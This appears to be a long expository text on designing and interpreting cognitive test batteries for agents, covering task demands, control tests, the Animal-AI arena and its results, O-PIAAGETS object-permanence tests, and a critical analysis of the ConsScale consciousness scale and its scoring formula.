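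In the classic case, Piaget judged object permanence in infants by whether they would search for a covered toy, which also requires planning and carrying out a reach. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used a test that required only looking. Five-month-old infants watched a screen swing up in front of a box and hide it. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped against the box. The researchers concluded that, months before they search for hidden objects, infants know that those objects still exist. Some critics have attributed the longer looking to what the infants found new or familiar in the display, so infants could pass the looking test without understanding object permanence.

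A test can also demand motivation. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on domestic chickens, argues that chicks often do better in tests that appeal to their social tendencies. It contrasts chicks that had trouble predicting where a moving ball would end up with chicks that chose the right screen in Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiments. However, the review says the chicks had imprinted on the ball in both cases, so motivation cannot easily explain the difference. Its other example is more convincing. When chicks had a cage-mate with them, they apparently used the direction in which their prey had moved.

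#### Smaller language models

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. None of the models had been through the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. For each ability, Hu and Frank compared a more demanding method of testing with a less demanding one:

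- Producing an answer or choosing one. The tasks were number patterns and trick questions. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the answer that comes to mind. In the less demanding version, the model did not have to write anything. The researchers checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.
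- Answering a question about language or simply processing the language. In the more demanding version, the model had to say which word was likely to come next in a text, or which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding version, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to the word or to each sentence, so it had no question to understand.

Hu and Frank call the advantage of the less demanding method the demand gap. It was significantly smaller for larger models on number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not on trick questions, where the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. Some models were also exceptions. In the Pythia family, for example, the gap between producing and choosing stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its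 training. The less demanding methods revealed both abilities earlier, so someone using only the demanding methods would have dated them too late. This is a serious problem for anyone studying which skills a model acquires first.

Less demanding methods also have drawbacks. A guesser is right half the time when choosing between two answers, but almost never when it has to write the answer itself. Choosing can also be harder than producing an answer. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that this was because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

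These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but task demands are still a problem. In the tasks that Wang reanalysed, a strict answer format probably made some parts look harder than the composites containing them. Task demands can affect stronger models too. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length failed completely on large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models had to list every move, and 15 discs take 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, more than the models could write in one answer. Critics reported much better results when they asked for a short program that would print the moves.

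It is debatable which version is the better test. Asking for a program removes the need to write a very long answer, but the program is a textbook exercise, so a model may pass by remembering it without being able to plan the moves. Output limits also do not seem to explain all the failures, because accuracy had already collapsed at ten discs, where the full list has only 1,023 moves.

### Control tests

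The best way to find out whether a demand matters is to change only that demand. If an agent fails to find food behind an opaque wall, the tester can run the same test with a transparent wall. An agent that also fails this control may be bad at steering or may not want the food, so its original failure is no evidence about object permanence. If the agent passes the control, it must have failed the original test because of a demand that hiding the food adds.

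However, hiding the food adds two demands, object permanence and memory. Varying how long the food stays hidden helps to separate them. An agent with a poor memory should do well after a short delay and worse after a long one, whereas an agent that does not understand that hidden things still exist should fail even when the food has only just disappeared.

A control can also introduce a demand that the main test lacks. To get food from behind a transparent wall, a subject has to stop itself from heading straight for the food it can see, so it might pass the main test and fail the control. Crosby and colleagues describe this self-restraint as a skill that animal researchers test in its own right, using food in a transparent cylinder open only at the ends. Removing the wall avoids the problem, but then the subject no longer has to make a detour, so the control differs from the main test in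 more than one way. It is safer to run both controls.

Controls should also be given under the same circumstances as the main tests. Voudouris and colleagues tested 30 children aged four to seven in the same simulated arena. With three hiding places, the children passed 61% of the tests with hidden food but only 47% of the controls with visible food. The difference was not statistically significant, and hiding the food is unlikely to have made it easier to find. But each child had ten of these tests and only one control, which was part of a tutorial at the start, when the children were still learning the game. Mixing controls and tests in a random order would have avoided this mismatch.

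### How researchers built O-PIAAGETS

The object-permanence battery that Burden, Voudouris and their colleagues used is called O-PIAAGETS, after Piaget. Voudouris and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It applies the same method in the Animal-AI arena, and the full battery has more than 13,000 tests that require object permanence and more than 250,000 basic ones that do not. The designers could make so many because a short text file defines each arena, and a program can generate variants by changing the objects' positions, sizes and colours.

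Burden and colleagues chose three types of test, or paradigms, from this battery. In all three, the food goes out of sight by itself, not because the agent has moved. Each paradigm has controls with a similar layout that the agent can pass without object permanence.

| Paradigm | Where the food goes | Tests of object permanence | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Behind one of three walls, which the agent reaches by a ramp | 359 | 239 |
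| Grid | Into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor | 191 | 239 |
| Chicks | Away from the agent and behind a barrier, partly in the dark | 36 | 1,195 |

The controls keep the obstacles of the main tests. In the grid controls, for example, the holes are too shallow to hide the food. To these Burden and colleagues added the 521 tests of basic skills, which, like the introductory tasks in Animal-AI, show whether a failure on a harder test means anything. (The parts add up to 2,780, although Burden and colleagues give the total as 2,188 different tests. They do not explain the discrepancy, but some controls may belong to more than one paradigm.)

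The tests also vary in features such as how long the food is hidden, the number of hiding places, the food's size and distance, and whether there is lava, so that a tester can see which features an agent's failures correlate with. Some features that vary, such as the colour of the walls, have nothing to do with object permanence. If an agent fails mainly when the walls are green, it probably has a problem with that colour.

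The main weakness is that the paradigms have uneven numbers of tests. Only the chick tests, which make up 36 of the 586 object permanence tests, can detect an agent that goes to where it last saw the food. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would fail every chick test but still pass 94% of all the object permanence tests. This is why simulated agents that followed it looked so much like agents that had object permanence. Reporting a separate score for each paradigm would make the difference obvious, since an agent following the rule would score 100% on two paradigms and 0% on the third.

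### Isolating a skill or testing it in combination

Controls and simplified tests help a tester isolate a skill, but removing the extra demands also removes the need to combine skills. Suppose the designer of the food task removes the ramps, leaves only one wall and places the agent right next to it. The new test measures object permanence much more purely, but an agent that forgets where the food is as soon as it has to cross a ramp will still pass.

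The psychologist Rachel Keen described a similar contrast in young children in 2003. Infants look longer at events in which a hidden object seems to pass through a solid barrier, which suggests that they expect it to stop. Yet when two-year-olds have to find a ball that has rolled behind a screen with several doors, they open doors more or less at random, even though the top of a barrier sticks up above the screen and shows where the ball must have stopped. They have to work out where the ball stopped, choose a door and open it, whereas the infants only have to notice that something looks wrong. Neither test alone can show whether the looking test reveals an ability that the search test hides or measures something weaker that is of little use in finding a ball.

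Which version to use depends on the question. To find out whether an agent has object permanence at all, the tester should remove as many other demands as possible. To predict whether it will find things in a cluttered building, the tester should keep those demands, because the agent will face them there too.

A battery can include both kinds, along with steps in between. The order of skills limits how many tests the designer has to write. If every test needs sight, and every test of object permanence also needs memory, only six combinations of the food task's four skills are possible:

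- sight
- sight and movement
- sight and memory
- sight, movement and memory
- sight, memory and object permanence
- all four

An agent that passes the first five tests and fails the last has shown each skill separately and several of them together. Its failure probably comes from having to combine the skills, provided that the last test does not make any single skill harder than before. This is difficult to ensure. For example, crossing a ramp takes time, so adding a ramp also means the agent must remember for longer. The designer should lengthen the delay in the simpler memory tests to match.

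### Confounds and their controls

A confound is anything other than the target ability that could explain a result. These are the main ones to look for in tests of hidden objects:

| Confound | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Smell or another leaked cue | The subject finds the food without having seen where it went | Leave out the hiding; mask or remove the cue |
| Signals from a person | Success drops when the handler does not know the answer | Use a handler and a scorer who do not know the answer |
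| Learned action sequence | Success is limited to familiar layouts | Use new layouts that need different movements |
| "Go where the food was last seen" | The subject passes the cup tests but fails when the food moves in the dark | Move the food during a blackout |
| "Go behind the largest wall" | The subject prefers the larger wall even when both could hide the food | Use walls of equal size, or food that fits behind either |
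| Trial and error | The subject visits several hiding places | Score the first choice only; use ramps that the agent cannot cross back over |
| Preference for one side | Nearly all the failures occur when the food is on the other side | Put the food in each position equally often |
| Guessing | Success is close to chance and varies between versions of the same test | Repeat the test in several versions and calculate the odds |
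| Poor movement or sight | The subject also fails when the food is visible | Use visible food in the same layout; test basic skills separately |
| Poor memory | Success falls as the delay gets longer | Vary how long the food is hidden |
| Lack of motivation | The subject ignores visible food that is easy to reach | Test plain food retrieval first; change the reward |
| Demanding answer format | The subject fails in one format and passes in another | Ask for the same knowledge in at least two formats |

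## Running an ordered battery on agents: Animal-AI

The Animal-AI arena, the setting of the food task, comes with a general battery of 900 tests that range from walking up to visible food to using tools. Since 2019, researchers have given all or part of this battery to competition entrants, children, newer learning agents and language models. The results are instructive partly because some agents passed tests without having the ability the tests were meant to measure, while others failed because they could not see or steer well enough.

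### The arena and its rules

The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. At each step the agent receives its own speed and an image of what is in front of it. It can go forwards, backwards or neither, and it can turn six degrees left, six degrees right or neither, which makes nine possible actions. It cannot jump or grasp, but it can push things by running into them.

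Designers build every test from a small stock of objects:

- Walls, tunnels and ramps, which do not move. Walls and tunnels may be transparent.
- Boxes and U-shaped or L-shaped blocks, which the agent can push or use to drag other things.
- Food. A green ball ends the test when the agent touches it, while a yellow ball adds to the score and lets the test go on.
- Hazards. Red balls and red zones end the test with a penalty, and orange zones make the score drain away faster.

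The designer can also turn the lights off, in which case the agent receives a black image.

The score starts at zero and rises when the agent gets food. If a test allows T steps, each step subtracts 1/T, so an agent that does nothing finishes on −1. The agent passes if its final score is above a threshold, which is usually high enough to require nearly all the food. When an ape chooses between cups, the experimenter can end the trial after one choice. Nobody intervenes during an Animal-AI test, so Crosby and colleagues limit the agent to one choice by starting it on a raised platform, which it can leave but not climb back onto.

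### Ten levels or twelve categories

The battery consists of 300 tasks in three variants each, which differ in details such as the starting position or the size of the food. Some publications divide the 900 tests into ten levels of 90, in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

1. Food retrieval: food in an open arena.
2. Preferences: a choice between better and worse food.
3. Obstacles: food behind walls, ramps or tunnels.
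4. Avoidance: food close to hazards.
5. Spatial reasoning: food whose position the agent has to infer, or food on a ledge.
6. Generalisation: earlier tasks in different colours.
7. Internal modelling: earlier tasks in which the lights go out.
8. Object permanence and working memory: food that moves out of sight.
9. Numerosity: a choice between different amounts of food.
10. Causal reasoning: food that the agent can reach only by moving another object.

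When Crosby and colleagues analysed the competition, they grouped the same tests into twelve categories, mostly by the kind of animal experiment they were based on. Judging by the numbers, levels 6 to 9 stayed the same, and the 540 tests in the other six levels became eight categories of unequal size. Level 2, for example, combines simple choices in a Y-shaped maze with tests of delayed gratification, in which the agent has to leave a small reward alone until a larger one arrives. The twelve categories separate these, which is better for diagnosis because the best agent passed 88% of the Y-mazes, while the best score on delayed gratification was 50%.

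The first of the twelve categories contains 162 introductory tests, which present each kind of object without interference from the others. They check sight, movement and motivation. If an agent gets food by climbing several ramps in a row but fails the introductory test with a single ramp, its success on the harder test was probably luck.

Neither grouping is a full dependency order. Levels 6 and 7 reuse tasks from the first five levels and so depend on them. But an agent can choose the larger of two visible piles of food, a level 9 task, without the object permanence that level 8 is meant to measure.

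### The case for starting with nonverbal skills

Matthew Crosby, one of the creators of Animal-AI, argued in 2020 that AI research should work upwards from skills like these. Alan Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of typed conversation. Crosby thought this encouraged researchers to model higher functions in isolation, although in every known thinking creature those functions depend on perception and movement. In his view, a better test would contain many kinds of task that animals or people can solve, ranging from easy to hard so that researchers always have a next problem to work on. Its details would be secret, since engineers can build a machine to pass almost any test they know in advance.

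Crosby thought it would be hard to deny that an agent that passed the whole battery could think, though he accepted that some kinds of thought may need language. The argument makes a good case for the battery as a research programme but is less convincing as a claim about what thinking requires. The fact that animals had perception and movement first doesn't show that thinking depends on them, and language models learned to do physics homework from text before they were asked to navigate around obstacles.

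### The 2019 competition

In the Animal-AI Olympics, 60 teams spent four months training agents for tests they had never seen. They had the full environment and could build any training arenas they liked. When a team submitted an agent, the team learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, used a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, with a network that could carry information from one step to the next. Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, trained the agent, studied its behaviour on a private set of tests, and then changed the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards to correct its mistakes. For example, a small reward for moving upwards made the agent seek out ramps. But the agent received this reward whether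 or not the ramp led anywhere useful, and the top agents learned how to use ramps but not when to use them.

The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The baseline is a simple program that the organisers wrote. The average covers only the entrants that beat the baseline overall, and the best scores in different categories may come from different entrants.

| Category | Tests | Baseline | Average entrant | Best entrant |
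|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
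| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Generalisation | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

(In spatial elimination, the agent has to work out where the food must be from the places where it is not.)

The best score on the introductory tests was only about three quarters, so many failures on higher-level tests may be due to weak basic skills. Outside the introductory tests and the mazes, the top agents also did not reliably solve all the variants of a task.

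### A baseline that follows colours

The baseline adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the image, then moves towards the colours of food and away from those of hazards. It has no memory and no concept of an object, yet it passed about 28% of the 900 tests, so it is a useful check on what each category requires.

It did as well as the average entrant on numerosity. The side with more food usually has more food-coloured pixels, so an agent can often choose correctly without counting. An agent that picks one of two piles at random is also right half the time. Even the best score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of a sense of number. Putting the smaller pile closer to the agent would make a better test, since nearby food takes up more of the image.

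On support and gravity, the baseline passed 11 of 27 tests, one fewer than the best entrant and about three more than the average. These tests are meant to require predicting where falling food will land, which the baseline cannot do. Crosby and colleagues found that trained agents did worse because many failed to recognise food in the upper half of the image, presumably as a result of training mainly with food on the ground. The category therefore produced false passes for the baseline and probably false failures for some entrants, so its scores are very weak evidence of which agents understood gravity.

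The baseline also beat the average entrant on delayed gratification, but by less than one test in 30. More importantly, it passed about a third of these tests even though it has no capacity to wait.

The internal-model tests have a similar problem. They are meant to require an agent to remember its surroundings when the lights go out, but in many of them the lights come back on, and an agent that only reacts to what it sees can then continue. The baseline passed 29% of the internal-model tests and 27% of the generalisation tests, which also reuse earlier tasks but have no darkness, so darkness apparently made little difference to its performance.

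The baseline's three zeros are more encouraging, though they are not equally strong evidence. The baseline can see food, move and seek rewards, but it cannot go round an obstacle, so its zero on detours is good evidence that the detour tests require the ability they target. Its zero on object permanence is much weaker evidence, because an agent that cannot go round a wall will not find food behind one, even if it understands that hidden objects still exist. A fairer baseline would have all the lower skills, like the program that steered round walls in the study with O-PIAAGETS.

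### Children in the same arena

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged six to ten. They excluded any child or agent that failed too many of the four level 1 tasks, which removed 7 of 59 children and 24 of the 54 agents with complete data.

On average, the children got 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. There was no significant difference on levels 1 and 2, though on level 1 this is partly due to the entry requirement. From level 3 onwards, the children did significantly better on every level. A randomly chosen agent had roughly a 3% chance of beating a randomly chosen child on level 3, and a 5% chance on level 8. Because the agents were already far behind on obstacles, their low scores on object permanence may be due to trouble getting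 round walls.

The children's scores fell from level to level, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between level and average score. The agents' scores showed no significant trend, and they did worse on level 3 than on levels 4, 5 and 7. An order of difficulty that suits children does not carry over to these agents. (The children always played the levels in the same order, so tiredness may account for some of their decline.)

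Two comparisons in the study work as control tests. The winning agent could get food from inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when it started inside the fence and the food was at the fence's point. The agents as a group also did far worse at fetching food in an oddly coloured arena than in an ordinary one. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on shortcuts specific to certain layouts and colours.

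The children's age made no significant difference to their performance, but when the researchers sorted them into two groups by performance, the groups differed in experience with joystick games. So the game seems to have required a skill that has little to do with reasoning about objects. The children also had twice as long as the agents for each task. Still, at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, including the tool-use tasks on which both groups did badly, so none was impossible.

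### Newer learning agents

In 2025 the developers described an updated arena in a second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*. They trained two agents on the battery itself. One used a standard version of PPO, and the other was Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and had recently set records in Minecraft. They also tested an agent that acted at random and a hand-written one that headed for food and turned aside when stuck. Instead of having to interpret an image, the hand-written agent received a direct reading of which objects lay in front of it and how far away they were.

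| Agent | Training steps | Trained on tests from the battery? | Rank out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr (competition winner) | 70 million | No | 1 |
| ironbar (runner-up) | 20 million | No | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million | Yes | 25 |
| Hand-written agent | None | No | 27 |
| Random agent | None | No | 60 |
| Standard PPO | 25 million | Yes | 61 |

The top two competition entrants both used customised versions of PPO, which came 61st in its standard form. The difference must come from factors such as the training arenas, the rewards and the changes to the network. A rank in this table therefore reflects how an agent was built and trained, and doesn't show how good its underlying algorithm is.

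Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling. However, the training schedule favours a result in which agents acquire the lower skills and not the higher ones, because it gives them more practice on the lower levels. The developers trained the agents for two million steps on level 1, two million on levels 1 and 2 together, and so on up to all ten levels, followed by another five million on all ten. If the steps were spread evenly over the tests in use, each level 1 test got about 210,000 steps of practice and each level 10 test about 23,000. A tester who wants to know whether skills emerge in a certain order should avoid such unequal practice.

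### Language models

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three multimodal models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model tried every task three times. At each step, the model received an image, wrote down its reasoning, and told the agent to go a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. After the agent carried out the command, the model received the next image. It could send at most 30 scripts of commands per task.

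The models passed some tests on levels 1 and 2, occasionally succeeded on levels 5, 6 and 8, and otherwise scored close to zero. They never did better than the ten best competition entrants, and the children did clearly better than the models overall. The researchers tried adding a worked example with pictures to the instructions on the first three levels only, and it made no notable difference.

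Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack some of children's common sense about physical things, but acknowledge that the controls may have hidden what the models could do. A model that turned fully around saw nothing while turning, so it could miss food at its side. The models also often lined up slightly wrong with the food and went just past it.

The instructions probably made this worse, because they forbade turns of less than 25 degrees. If the food is 20 units away and 12 degrees to the right, going straight ahead misses it by about four units, and the smallest permitted turn misses by about as much on the other side. The model could correct its aim with two larger turns in opposite directions, but the instructions told it to wait for a new image after each movement, so this would use up two of its 30 scripts. The children could adjust their course continuously. With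 movement this difficult, near-zero scores on object permanence or tool use are weak evidence about either ability.

These models are also more than two years old, and there seem to be no published results from the arena for models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark in which multimodal models act in simulated physical environments. Even the best models of the time struggled with precise multi-step plans and were better at describing physical events than at using that knowledge to predict and control them. That fits the results from Animal-AI, although poor control could explain some of the gap there too.

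### Does training in the arena undermine the tests?

Agents need some training in the arena to learn to seek green balls, but testers must decide what else they may practise. *The Animal-AI Environment*, the original 2019 paper, reports an experiment that gives an idea of how much this choice matters. One agent trained on mazes with a two-by-two layout, and another on arenas with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each reached the food in four kinds of maze.

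| Training | Two-by-two | Three-by-three | Scrambled | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The first agent does far better than the second on the familiar maze, but the two do almost equally well on the circular maze. Practice on the test itself therefore mostly improved performance on that test, and a tester who used only two-by-two mazes would have greatly overestimated the first agent's general navigation skill.

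The competition avoided this problem by keeping its tests secret, but the organisers then published all 900. They planned a new hidden set, and the 2019 paper already included a request that anyone using the published tests disclose how they trained their agents. The developers disclosed that Dreamer-v3 and PPO had trained on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, so a third of the tests they later faced were exact repeats and the rest were close variants. Both agents ranked low despite this advantage. Comparing their scores on the repeats with those on the other two variants would give some idea of how much they had memorised.

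Practising the lower skills does much less harm than practising the higher tests. To measure object permanence, a tester needs to know that the agent can get round walls, and it doesn't matter whether the agent learned this from the tests used to check it. But the hidden-food tests that measure object permanence have to be new to the agent.

The right amount of basic training also depends on the agent's body. In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) replaced the rolling ball with a four-legged agent that has to control eight joints. Moving around was almost effortless in Animal-AI, but here it became a separate skill. They therefore added a level below level 1, in which the agent only has to reach food directly in front of it, and one at the top for walking on rough ground. Their program generates the arenas at random to make them harder to memorise, and they reserved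 some for later evaluations. They did not report results for any agent.

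## Scoring by cumulative levels: ConsScale

After running a battery, a tester has to summarise dozens of results to say what the agent can do. One way to do this is with ConsScale, a 13-level scale for artificial agents that the computer scientists Raúl Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis introduced in 2008. An agent reaches a level only if it has every skill in that level and in all the levels below it. This rule is stricter than the Animal-AI competition's count of passes, in which a pass on a high-level test makes up for a failure on a low-level one.

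The designers associate the skills, such as attention, planning and self-recognition, with consciousness. A Guttman scale describes an order that researchers have found in subjects' results, whereas ConsScale's designers fixed the order in advance. Their order determines an agent's grade even if agents' results do not fit it.

### The levels

The three lowest levels are reference points with no skills to test. A system at level −1 has no clear boundary with its surroundings. At level 0, it has a body but cannot sense or act. At level 1, it has sensors and a means of acting, but nothing connects them. The table lists the other ten levels as they stood in 2009. The last column gives the score, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, of an agent that has every skill up to that level and none above it.

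| Level | What it adds | Comparison | Skills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Reactive | Fixed reflexes | Virus | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 Adaptive | Learning new reflexes, sensing its own state | Earthworm | 2 | 2.22 |
| 4 Attentional | Attention, trial and error, simple plans | Fish | 10 | 12.21 |
| 5 Executive | Switching between several goals | Four-legged mammal | 5 | 41.23 |
| 6 Emotional | Assessing its own condition, learning general lessons | Monkey | 5 | 101.08 |
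| 7 Self-conscious | Recognising itself, using tools | Child of 18 months | 7 | 200.03 |
| 8 Empathic | Modelling others, cooperating, making tools | Chimpanzee | 5 | 341.45 |
| 9 Social | Lying, reporting its thoughts, forming a culture | Child of four | 4 | 524.54 |
| 10 Human-like | Advanced language, passing the Turing test | Adult human | 4 | 745.74 |
| 11 Super-conscious | Managing several streams of consciousness | None | 1 | 1,000 |

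*ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, the designers' fuller description, defines a basic emotion more narrowly than usual, as an automatic judgement that something is good or bad for the agent's goals. A positive emotion makes the agent approach the thing, and a negative one makes the agent retreat from it.

The designers took the order of the levels mainly from animal evolution and child development, and an ability that appears later does not necessarily depend on the earlier ones. The comparisons with animals are also debatable. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, a small fish, passed a version of the mirror test, in which an animal notices a mark on its own body by looking in a mirror. Other researchers dispute that this shows self-recognition. If it does, either some fish belong at least three levels higher than ConsScale places them, or self-recognition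 does not require everything in levels 5 and 6.

### Turning generic skills into tests

"Selecting relevant sensory information" is too vague to test directly. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009), in *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, work through an example using Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which each player tries to kill as many of the others as possible. They first list what a computer-controlled player, or bot, can perceive (players, ammunition and weapons) and what it can do (such as move, jump, turn, fire and send chat messages). They then restate each skill in these terms and describe behaviour that would be evidence of it. These are some of their examples:

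| Level | Skill | Evidence in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reflexes | Backs up after bumping into something |
| 3 | Learning to use its own state | Looks for health packs when its health is low |
| 4 | Ignoring irrelevant information | Ignores ammunition during a fight if it has enough |
| 4 | Judging its own performance | Stops running away if this does not reduce the damage |
| 5 | Switching between tasks | Leaves a fight to heal, then resumes the attack |
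| 6 | Learning general lessons | Attacks lone enemies and runs away from groups |
| 7 | Using tools | Uses a box or barrel as a shield |
| 8 | Modelling other players | Predicts an enemy's escape route and blocks it |
| 9 | Cunning | Prepares an ambush |

The list makes the scale much more concrete, and some of the choices are careful. For example, firing a weapon does not count as tool use, because the game already provides for it, so the bot has to find a new use for an object.

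However, a bot can pass several of these tests without having the skill they are meant to test. The level 3 skill is learning, but a programmer can make a bot look for health packs with one fixed rule, and following a fixed rule is a level 2 skill. A rule for running away from groups is only slightly more complicated. To test for learning, an observer would have to compare the bot's behaviour before and after it had the relevant experience.

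The designers, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, were aware of this problem. In *Strategies for Measuring Machine Consciousness* (2009), they argue that testers should also inspect how a system works, partly so that pre-programmed behaviour does not fool them. A full ConsScale rating therefore requires certain components, such as a memory at level 3 and an attention mechanism at level 4. This check is useful, but a bot with a memory can still look for health packs because of a fixed rule.

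Observers are another source of error. Arrabales and colleagues warn that people tend to attribute mental states to bots that lack them. They recommend formal protocols such as the BotPrize, a contest in which people try to tell bots from human players. But the contest measures how often people mistake a bot for a person, so it does not remove this tendency.

The designers also wanted the higher-level tests to require most of the lower skills wherever possible. If they all did, the cumulative rule would hardly be needed, because an agent with a gap at level 4 would fail the level 5 tests anyway. The rule matters mainly when a higher-level test does not require the lower skills or when the assumed order of the levels is wrong.

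### Function and experience

ConsScale covers the function of abilities associated with consciousness, but it does not show whether an agent has experiences. Arrabales and colleagues state that it gives no account of phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to see red or feel pain. They reason that researchers should first learn to measure the functions, and that doing so may later help them study experience.

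*ConsScale Levels of Consciousness* describes level 6 as the first at which an agent can to some extent be regarded as conscious. Nothing in the tests supports this. An agent that monitors its own condition and changes its behaviour accordingly has a useful skill, but that doesn't show that it feels anything. It is safest to treat "emotional" and "self-conscious" as labels for groups of skills.

### The score in three steps

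An agent's level does not reflect any skills it has above its first gap. The designers therefore added the ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS), which counts every skill but is meant to favour agents that acquire them in the right order.

The first step is to work out how far the agent meets each level. If it has n of the J skills in level i, then

Lᵢ = (n + 10 − J)³ ÷ 1,000,

or 0 if it has none of them. Ten is the largest number of skills in any level, so a complete level always gives 1. The designers chose a curve instead of a straight line to represent synergy, the idea that each new skill is worth more to an agent that already has related ones.

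The second step combines the levels into a cumulative level score, in which higher levels count for less:

CLS = (L₂ ÷ 1)² + (L₃ ÷ 2)² + (L₄ ÷ 3)² + … + (L₁₁ ÷ 10)²

The third step stretches the result so that it runs from 0 to 1,000:

CQS = (exp(CLS⁵ ÷ 0.97062765) − 1) ÷ 10,

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

In 2009 the designers applied the score to three simple bots they had written for Unreal Tournament 3, another game in the series. Reactive-Bot has fixed reflexes, such as backing up when it bumps into another bot. Adaptive-Bot can also learn new reflexes, such as running to a safer place when it takes damage. Attentional-Bot can also pay attention to other bots, judge whether they are friends or enemies, and escape from attackers.

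| Step | Reactive-Bot | Adaptive-Bot | Attentional-Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.216 |
| CLS | 1 | 1.250 | 1.255 |
| CQS | 0.18 | 2.22 | 2.38 |

Attentional-Bot has six of the ten skills in level 4, so L₄ = 6³ ÷ 1,000 = 0.216. Dividing L₄ by 3 and squaring the result gives 0.005, which raises the cumulative score from 1.250 to 1.255 but leaves the bot at level 3.

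These ratings follow largely from what the designers had programmed into each bot, so they illustrate the arithmetic but do little to test the scale. They do show how much completing a level raises the score. Six level 4 skills add only 0.16. Nine would bring the score to about 5.1 and the tenth would bring it to 12.2, so the last skill adds more than twice as much as the first nine together. This synergy is an assumption, because nobody measured how much better a bot plays when it has the tenth skill as well as the other nine.

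### Where the score and the levels disagree

The designers say that if each level is either complete or empty, an agent's level can be read from its score. For example, a score of 2.83 lies between 2.22 and 12.21, so the agent must be at level 3. To explain the cumulative rule, they compare two imaginary agents. One does well at levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but falls short at level 4, so it is only at level 3. The other has everything up to level 4 and nothing above it, so it ranks higher.

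The formula reverses this ranking. Even if the first agent has no level 4 skills at all, its cumulative score is

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36 = 1.380,

compared with 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 1.361 for the second agent. The final scores are about 17.3 and 12.2. Anyone who read off the first agent's level from its score would put it at level 4, where it has no skills. Missing level 4 costs an agent 0.111 in the cumulative score, and completing levels 5, 6 and 7 adds 0.130, so three higher levels are enough to make up for it. The score is therefore partly compensatory, although the levels are strictly conjunctive.

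A gap at level 2 has a very different effect. An agent with every skill on the scale except the only one at level 2 scores about 0.005, far less than Reactive-Bot, which has only that skill. It is hard to see why fixed reflexes should matter so much, since an agent that learned all its responses and could plan, cooperate and hold a conversation would be more capable than Reactive-Bot by almost any standard.

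The first step is also flawed, because an agent's score for a level depends on how many skills the level contains, which the designers wanted to avoid. An agent with one of the two skills in level 3 gets 9³ ÷ 1,000 = 0.729 for that level, while an agent with five of the ten in level 4 gets only 0.125, although each has half the skills. Listing one skill as two can therefore change an agent's score even if its abilities stay the same.

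Arrabales and colleagues acknowledge that a single number leaves out a lot, and recommend also plotting the values of L for levels 2 to 10 on a radar chart, with one axis per level. The chart would make the first imaginary agent's gap at level 4 obvious. But it still treats small and large levels unevenly, so a plain list of skills is more reliable.

### The branching revision

*The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* (2010) replaced the single chain of levels with a partial order of skills, called a dependency hierarchy. Arrabales describes it in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Development of Consciousness in Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Arrabales Moreno, 2011). Recognising oneself, for example, requires an accurate map of one's own body. No skill depends on another in the same level or a higher one.

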